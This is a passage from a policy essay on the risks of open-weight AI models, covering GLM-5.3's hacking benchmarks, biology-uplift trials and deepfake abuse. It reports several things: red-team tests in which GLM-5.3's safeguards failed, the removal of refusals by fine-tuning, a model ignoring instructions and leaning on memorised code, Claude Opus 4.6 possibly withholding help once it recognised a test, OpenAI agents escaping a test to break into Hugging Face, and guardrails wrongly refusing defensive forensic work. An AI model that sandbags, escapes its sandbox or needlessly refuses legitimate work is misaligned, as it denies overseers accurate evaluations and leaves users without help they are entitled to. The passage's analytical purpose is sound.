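A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner doesn't want. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A model that can find vulnerabilities can help defenders repair them or help attackers break in before they are repaired. The signatories of the July letter expect defenders to gain from open weights, but Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to. Three weeks after the letter, a Chinese developer announced a model that each side of this disagreement could cite as evidence.

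### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it needed the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own services. Only selected partners and verified users got its most sensitive security functions, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed a model's weights for safety reasons before.

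Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June. All the improvement came from further training, according to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026). In part of that training, the model practised security tasks in controlled environments, and Z.ai reports that its security abilities grew "faster than we expected". Another group with enough computing power could in principle have trained the published GLM-5.2 weights in a similar way. Tests before a release measure what a model can do at the time and may miss what somebody could later train it to do.

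Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the weights. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication, but argued that defenders needed an "open shield" because attackers could already exploit openness. By contrast, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with nearly the best cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI.

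Z.ai went ahead. Its Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, though this counts downloads rather than people.

### What outside testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

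Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each vulnerability, a model receives an unpatched copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The exploits range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

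Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. On this test, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on 100 random tasks from a private benchmark, each of which required taking full control of a running program. It succeeded in four, while GLM-5.2 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Four is a small number, but the comparison with GLM-5.2 is the relevant one for marginal risk, because anyone could already download that model.

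In further tests, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to look for unreported vulnerabilities. In one session, it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work and cost $20.40. Because the people involved were security researchers, these sessions show how much the model can speed up an expert, but they are much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with it.

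GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak, failing between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated attacks, and modified copies appeared within days.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it chose and ran the tests itself. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can help defenders. CAISI's conclusion supports their general finding that GLM-5.3 is a large step for open-weight models, but not necessarily their finding that it nearly tied with Mythos Preview.

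More support came in October from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Each attack had several stages, so the model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the thirteen tasks and completed three at least once. Irregular had not recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

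Closed models still did far better in Irregular's other assessments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a result of twelve out of twelve. The scenarios differed, so these results are not directly comparable, but the gap between open and closed models looks wider for whole attacks than for single exploits. According to The Straits Times, Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Irregular's findings. Its argument for publishing the weights remains the one it made at the launch.

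### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the most detailed public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models did on 70 short tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. The tasks ranged from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

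The institute also uses simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges. A model may also get stuck on a range because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks the skill for the next step.

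CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with different tests. It rated the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best closed models. It did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. It completed all of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

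The scores available for all these models look like this:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Best closed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known vulnerabilities (Z.ai) | 77% | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a full exploit (Z.ai) | 24% | 32% | 54% | 78% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, longer time limit (Z.ai) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |
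| "The Last Ones": average steps out of 32 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 11 | 17 | not tested | 28.5 |

The first three rows come from Z.ai's model card, and Z.ai ran the tests of GLM-5.3 itself. The model leads on CyberGym by less than one percentage point in a single run, so it is safer to call the result a tie. By Z.ai's own figures, it is well behind the best closed models at building exploits.

Z.ai's 54 per cent on ExploitBench and Anthropic's 12 per cent measure different things. Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress, such as causing a crash, and combines what the model achieved over repeated tries. Anthropic's figure is the share of single attempts that ended in a complete exploit. Anthropic earlier reported that Mythos Preview had fully exploited 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, counting any that it fully exploited in either of two versions of the test. That kind of count should matter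 most to an attacker who can try as often as he likes, while the success rate per attempt matters more to one who has a single chance before somebody notices.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested, based on the Kimi K3 results, that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That inference was reasonable in August, but it became weaker a few weeks later, when another open-weight model produced complete exploits in Anthropic's tests. The two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it can hack. A government that tested only the open-weight model with the best general ability could miss the most dangerous one.

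CAISI estimates the lag for GLM-5.3 at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate, using a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber ability. Since the testers used different tasks, the difference doesn't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. All the estimates for 2026 are between four and seven months.

### What an attack costs

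Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus.

A cheap attempt may achieve less, and the DeepSeek model did not get far on the range. AISI therefore also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices at other hosting companies may differ, and an attacker who wants complete privacy has to pay for his own machines.

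Low costs help defenders too, since a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software can afford to check it more often. But attackers can spread the cost over thousands of targets and profit even if only a few attacks succeed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that security researchers were already worried about how cheap and accessible GLM-5.2 had made advanced hacking.

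The comparison with closed models understates what an open release adds for most criminals. The two institutes tested American models without the filters and other outer safeguards that ordinary customers face. A criminal with a normal account would get refusals and might lose the account, but he can run GLM-5.3 with nobody watching. An open-weight model that tests as less capable may therefore be the best hacking tool he can get.

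### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than real networks. The model starts with access to the network, and the testers have built in a path to the goal. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institutes conclude from Kimi K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directs it to and gets it inside. That conclusion doesn't cover better-defended targets, such as a bank with a security team.

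ExploitBench is narrow in a different way. It covers one component of one browser, and the test supplies the flaw, so the model does not have to find it. CyberGym also uses known vulnerabilities. When models do search for new ones, most of what they turn up can be worthless. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the research behind CyberGym, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities. An attacker needs the skill to do that checking, or a model that can do it.

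Models may also do well on tests by recalling code from training. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities that testers had planted in open-source software. The model had probably seen much of the original code in training, and by recalling it could identify what the testers had changed. Recalled code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by supplying the first clue and sometimes only by supporting what the model had already found. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Real software that nobody has altered has no clean original to recall, so these results cast doubt on absolute scores. They cast less doubt on the ranking, because closed models rely on memory too.

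Other features of the tests lead them to understate what attackers could do. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open-weight models, whereas a criminal group might spend months improving its tools around one model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in safeguards intact. The benchmarks also leave out most of the work involved in crime, such as writing convincing emails or sorting through stolen files. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most criminals back, so a privately run model that helps a little with many tasks could change more than a model that excels at writing exploits. If he is right, open-weight models became dangerous before they could produce the exploits that worry Anthropic.

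### Attacks that have already happened

There is little evidence from real attacks. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is software that lets a model carry out a task step by step. Open-source agents can run on closed models as well as open ones, so the attack may not have used an open-weight model.

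Keeping a model's weights private does not always prevent cyberattacks, and some of the best-documented attacks involve closed models. ASPI's *Operation Endgame targets global malware networks* cites a Wall Street Journal report that hackers working for the Chinese state used Anthropic's technology in September 2025 to automate break-ins, targeting dozens of companies and foreign governments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face.

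The developer of a closed model can investigate its customers' attacks because they run on its computers. When a gang runs an open model such as GLM-5.2 on rented machines, its victims may never learn that an AI model was involved, let alone which one. We should therefore expect to hear more about attacks with closed models even if attacks with open ones are just as common, so the reports don't show that closed models are the greater danger in practice. We can't tell from the short public record how much harm open-weight models have done, but it does show that attackers were willing and able to use AI before open-weight models reached their present level.

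### What defenders have gained

The clearest case of open weights helping a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face first tried to use leading closed models. Investigators often have to take an attacker's code apart to understand it, and the guardrails on models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged this as an attempt to build an exploit and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face then turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which did help.

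Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because more capable models would not do the job. CAISI's tests suggest why GLM-5.2 did. It refused most of the openly malicious requests on a list of 30, but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. Its compliance with such tasks made it useful to Hugging Face and would make it equally useful to an intruder. A request to analyse an exploit looks much the same whoever sends it, so a model that cannot check who is asking will either turn away some defenders or help some attackers.

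Closed developers can check who uses their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the ones with the strongest hacking skills. If Hugging Face had already had this access, it might not have needed an open model. But a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval, and many hospitals, small firms and foreign agencies may never get it. An organisation that has already downloaded an open model doesn't need approval. It can also keep evidence of the break-in on its own machines, which matters when the attack may have come from a model made by the company that would otherwise process that evidence.

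The largest known benefits to defenders came through controlled access. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to trusted defenders but not the public. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla, an enthusiastic supporter of open weights, had early access and identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the model's help before releasing version 150, as Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports.

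Z.ai ran a similar search with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and a laboratory at Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). After experts checked the results and removed duplicates, the company counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It rated 1,097 of them medium to high in severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Maintainers of other open-source projects could also ask the company for a scan.

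These figures come from the companies whose models found the vulnerabilities, and they count trivial flaws alongside serious ones. Z.ai also ran its search before it published the weights of GLM-5.3, so the search shows only that a capable model helps defenders, not that they needed its weights to be public. Open weights extend that help to defenders the developer hasn't chosen to give access.

On this evidence, publishing a strong hacking model immediately probably helps attackers more than defenders, if most defenders can get a comparable model another way. Attackers gain a tool that nobody can monitor or withdraw, while many defenders already have something better. Where defenders lack access to a closed model, publication may well help them more than it helps attackers. The security case for open weights therefore weakens as closed developers share their best models more widely with hospitals,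 volunteers and foreign governments.

### What a head start is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. A simple calculation shows how much a few months might matter.

Suppose a new closed model can find a batch of flaws that earlier models could not, and defenders repair half of the remaining ones every four months. After *t* months, the share left is (1/2)^(*t*/4). If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, 50 per cent of the flaws are still there for attackers to find. If it appears after seven months, about 30 per cent are. The speed of repair is an assumption, so the table also shows a faster and a slower one:

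| Head start | Half repaired every 2 months | Half repaired every 4 months | Half repaired every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 85% left | 92% left | 97% left |
| 4 months | 25% left | 50% left | 79% left |
| 7 months | 9% left | 30% left | 67% left |
| 10 months | 3% left | 18% left | 56% left |

Z.ai's two-week delay may have helped it test the model, but it gave other people little time to fix the flaws it had found. When the company announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of its 2,436 findings. It was still notifying the affected projects about the rest, and most of those flaws were probably unfixed when the weights came out. The delay hardly inconvenienced the public, though, since anyone could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's service in the meantime.

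The narrowing of the gap that AISI measured matters more. The midpoint of its range fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. If half the remaining flaws are repaired every four months, the share still unrepaired at the end of the gap rises from 25 per cent to about 39 per cent.

The calculation treats a flaw as gone once the software's maker has repaired it, but users still have to install the repair. Hospitals and factories can take years, and some devices never receive updates. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to make more use of known flaws that many users had not yet patched. A published repair can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3-Flash's $20.40 exploit started from flaws that were already public. A rush of repairs may therefore put users who update slowly at greater risk for a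 while.

It also treats all flaws alike, although a single one may be enough to break in. If a company's systems contain ten serious flaws, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of remaining unrepaired, the chance that at least one remains is 99.9 per cent. If each flaw has a 30 per cent chance of remaining, the figure is still 97 per cent. The extra three months barely protect this company from an attacker who can find and use any remaining flaw. They help much more against attackers who succeed only now and then, because they have fewer chances with an average of three flaws left than with five.

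New software brings new flaws, so there will always be some. Some attackers can also use closed models without waiting for open-weight ones, as in the Chinese campaign that used Anthropic's technology. A lag between closed and open-weight models doesn't protect a program if its maintainers can't access the closed model or lack the money to fix the flaws it finds.

Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, has published an argument that stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models is "an unwinnable battle". On this view, governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and put more effort into securing government and private systems than into guardrails and export bans. The calculation partly supports this. With a four-month lag, repairing flaws twice as fast cuts the share of flaws left unrepaired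 from 50 per cent to 25, as doubling the lag to eight months would. Faster repair also protects people from attackers who already have a capable model, which a longer lag cannot do.

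## Biological weapons and sexual images: how much do open models add?

A tester can run an exploit on a spare computer to see whether it works, but no comparable test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would be safe or legal. Researchers instead judge that danger from written tests and harmless laboratory work. Nonconsensual sexual images, by contrast, are already common, but it is hard to establish how many of them exist because someone published a model's weights.

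### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by checking how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

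They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a million dollars or more to spend on computing, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. Then they trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser. They also trained a version for hacking, but it improved only slightly and remained worse at it than OpenAI's closed o3 model.

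The team gave the biology version four tests, which covered planning, practical know-how that experts rarely write down, and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and did worse on the other three tests. It was generally better than the open-weight models, but its lead was clear on only one test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

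OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the decision to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to the level the company calls "High", at which it would meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the company's own best training methods had not brought the model to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly so.

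The second answer is weaker than it looks. The close match was between the other open-weight models and gpt-oss as released, without extra training or a browser. The retrained gpt-oss did better than the other models, but OpenAI had not retrained those. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could already get from the other models. Nobody compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss with the most dangerous version of DeepSeek R1, a comparison that would show how much the release added.

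OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. As with the hacking tests, this comparison understates what an open release adds if the closed model's safeguards work well.

Still, OpenAI tested its model against a fixed limit as well as comparing it with other models, and found it below that limit. OpenAI set the limit itself, and its own staff judged the result. The margin may not have been large. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as a "High" model in biology, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

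### From good answers to laboratory work

A model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to someone doing it. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A novice, unlike those experts, might not know how to ask a good question or recognise a bad answer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus.

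Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

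Other results suggest that AI helped a little. About 69 per cent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, although chance could explain the difference. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like.

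The trial gave participants a working laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The participants were ordinary beginners with four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result does not show what a more practised user could do, or what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

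The trial shows even less about open models, because it tested only closed models and compared them with the internet. To measure what an open release adds, researchers would have to compare a group using an open-weight model with its refusals removed to a group using the closed models available to ordinary customers, with all their filters working. At the time, open-weight models were generally somewhat weaker than the closed models in the trial, so they probably would not have helped the novices more. This is a guess based on general ability, which turned out to be a poor guide to hacking skill.

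Newer evidence on closed models is mixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 paper, finds that models now help a great deal with information and substantially with design. Their help with a whole project, from first idea to finished result, remains low and uncertain, and it has not risen steadily from one model to the next. The paper also notes that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to help less than expected in a trial with experts, possibly because it recognised the test and withheld help.

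There is even less public evidence on the newest open-weight models. The outside tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 described above measured hacking but not biology. The OpenAI study is probably still the most detailed public account of what help with biology an attacker could get from an open-weight model, and it describes a model from August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), published a year later, still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

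Specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules also matter here, and most of them have open weights. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23 per cent of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. More than three-fifths of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3 per cent of 375 tools. Until recently a user needed training to operate such a tool, but a general model can increasingly operate one on request. A new open-weight language model might therefore add risk by making older tools easier to use, and a test of the language model alone could miss that risk.

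### Sexual images and the models made for them

People already misuse open image models. Stability AI released the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and people soon began adapting it to produce pictures of particular individuals. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two model hubs, Civitai and Hugging Face, for these adapted versions. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total since November 2022.

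Most of these versions are small add-on files that change what a published model produces. A person can make one in 15 minutes from about 20 pictures, using a home computer with a powerful graphics card. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 of them and found that 96 per cent depicted women. The subjects ranged from film stars to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and there was no sign that they had consented. The descriptions of many add-ons indicated a sexual purpose, which the sites' rules forbade.

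These figures are counts of models and downloads. They don't show how many images people made, because some people never use a file they download and others make thousands of pictures with one. Not every add-on was for sexual images, and the search could not find files that people exchange in private. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they judged each model's purpose from its name and description.

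The best figures on AI-generated sexual images of children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and works to have it taken down. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, from 491 reports, up from 193 reports the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) adds that 65 per cent of the videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of non-AI criminal videos. Offenders often train add-ons on photographs of real victims, so children whose abuse ended years ago can appear in new material.

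The foundation's analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). A British service that helps children get intimate pictures of themselves blocked online had already received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake or manipulated, more than in all of 2025. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the child abuse material that the foundation handles. The totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so they do not measure how much exists.

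### How much of this comes from open models

Open models seem to be responsible for much of it. The add-ons work only because people can download and change the underlying model. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 models on offer on one dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likeness of known victims. Once someone has saved one of these models, it works offline.

The timing of releases also provides some evidence. Hawkins and colleagues found that people began making deepfake add-ons faster after Flux, another open-weight image generator, was released in August 2024. Several open video generators came out in 2025, when abuse videos multiplied. The IWF says its analysts saw offenders take up these models immediately and that the wider choice may have contributed to the rise, but it does not systematically record which model produced each video. Better technology would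 probably have led to more videos anyway, but offenders would have found it harder to use if every good video generator had been behind a filter.

Closed services have produced such images too. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, it turned photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures at the request of users on the social network X. Keeping the weights private did not protect the victims, because xAI lacked adequate safeguards. But it did allow xAI, unlike Stability AI, to restrict the feature for everyone after the outcry.

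Much of the abuse also comes through services that are hard to classify as open or closed. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake naked picture, and the foundation's analysts have found chatbot sites that generate criminal images alongside sexual conversations. Customers of either need no technical skill and download nothing, but the operator may be running an open-weight model, in which case the model's release made the service possible. Nobody can properly divide the images between open and closed models without knowing which models each service runs.

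Bengio and colleagues describe a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that somebody had made intimate images of them without consent. The survey shows that the harm is widespread, but a victim is unlikely to know which model the offender used. An image file sometimes contains a record of the software that made it, but offenders can remove that record.

Applying the marginal-risk steps to the two harms shows how different the gaps are:

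| Step | Biological weapons | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | A novice or small group trying to make a known pathogen | Anyone with photographs of a victim and access to a computer or an app |
| Risk without open models | Very uncertain, because attacks are rare and much of the evidence is secret | Substantial: people already used photo-editing software and closed services |
| Defences without open models | Control of materials, checks on DNA orders, filters on closed models | Criminal law, removal of images, filters on closed services |
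| Evidence of added risk | Written tests from 2025 and a trial that used only closed models | Thousands of add-ons, millions of downloads and analysts' observations |
| Difficulty of defending | Checks on DNA orders work whichever model an attacker used, but leave other routes open | Model hubs can delete files, but saved copies keep working |
| Main uncertainty | Whether good answers lead to success in a laboratory | How many of the images people would have made anyway |

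For biology, the evidence is missing at the fourth step. The tests measure what a model knows, and the trial shows that a lack of knowledge may not be what holds novices back, but neither measures what happens when an open-weight model becomes available. We can infer little from the absence of a known attack, since a model could double a very small risk without anyone noticing for years.

There is enough evidence to conclude that open models have added to the harm from sexual images. People can make add-ons that generate images of a particular victim, use them in private and share them, all of which is harder on closed services with working filters. How much harm open models have added is unknown. They have probably added more for child abuse material than for fake nudes of adults, because operators of mainstream closed services have strong legal reasons to block sexual images of children,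 whereas many nudify apps are built to make fake nudes of women.

A developer deciding whether to release a new model has to judge the two harms differently. A new image generator will reach people who already want to abuse one, and the developer can study how they used earlier models. For biological weapons, the developer has no such record and has to rely on tests without knowing how well they predict real attacks. The possible harm from biological weapons is also far greater, which could justify more caution on weaker evidence.

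### Why comparing each release with the last lets risk grow

Suppose experts agree on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and consider a score of 80 too high for a public model. The best open-weight model scores 50. Developers follow a rule that lets them publish any model that scores no more than 4 points above the best one people can already download. The first new model scores 54, the next 58, and the eighth 82. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but together the releases have passed the limit.

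Imprecise tests make this easier. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points. On such a test, a model that is 4 points better than its predecessor may appear no different, so a series of improvements could go unnoticed.

Something similar may already have happened with images. People had been making deepfakes with Stable Diffusion for two years when Flux was released. People made add-ons faster after the release, although a developer could reasonably have argued that one more image generator would change little.

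Closed models can raise the starting point too. If a developer counts whatever a determined attacker could get from the best closed model as already available, each new closed model makes the next open release appear to add less. This happens even if the closed model's safeguards stop nearly everyone, unless the developer accounts for them in the comparison.

OpenAI was aware of the problem. Wallace and colleagues caution that developers should consider the total risk as well as the added risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that a comparison with existing models is "based on a moving target" and that no outsider supervised OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's limit also does not bind other developers. Within weeks, Özcan and colleagues write, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

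Developers could avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the internet as it was before capable AI, much as Hong's trial compared people with and without AI. Every release would then count towards the same total. But once a dangerous model is public, refusing to publish another of equal ability would prevent little harm, so comparing it with existing models would give the right answer for that single decision. A fixed limit does most good if it applies to all developers and they respect it before anyone has crossed it.

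Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They argue that these models need a different safety margin because a developer can do so little after release. An open developer would presumably have to stop further below the threshold than a closed one.

Besides the number, a useful threshold must state how much doubt is acceptable, because testing may not establish that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

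## Can safeguards survive in a model that anyone can modify?

Filters like those around a closed model are separate programs, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Publishing a filter with the weights may still help, since a school that runs the model will probably want one. But the developer can rely only on what is in the weights to guard against people who mean harm.

Most safeguards in a model's weights are trained refusals. A model trained to refuse a question about viruses usually retains the information needed to answer, and further training can make it answer. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

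Researchers have therefore looked for defences that do more than make a model refuse requests. They judge these defences by tamper resistance, the effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards or restore a removed ability by changing its weights. They often measure that effort in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights change slightly.

### Filtering the training data

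A model can't reveal from memory what it never learned. To find out how well this works as a safeguard, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted models that knew ordinary biology but little about biological threats. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of specialised terms, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data.
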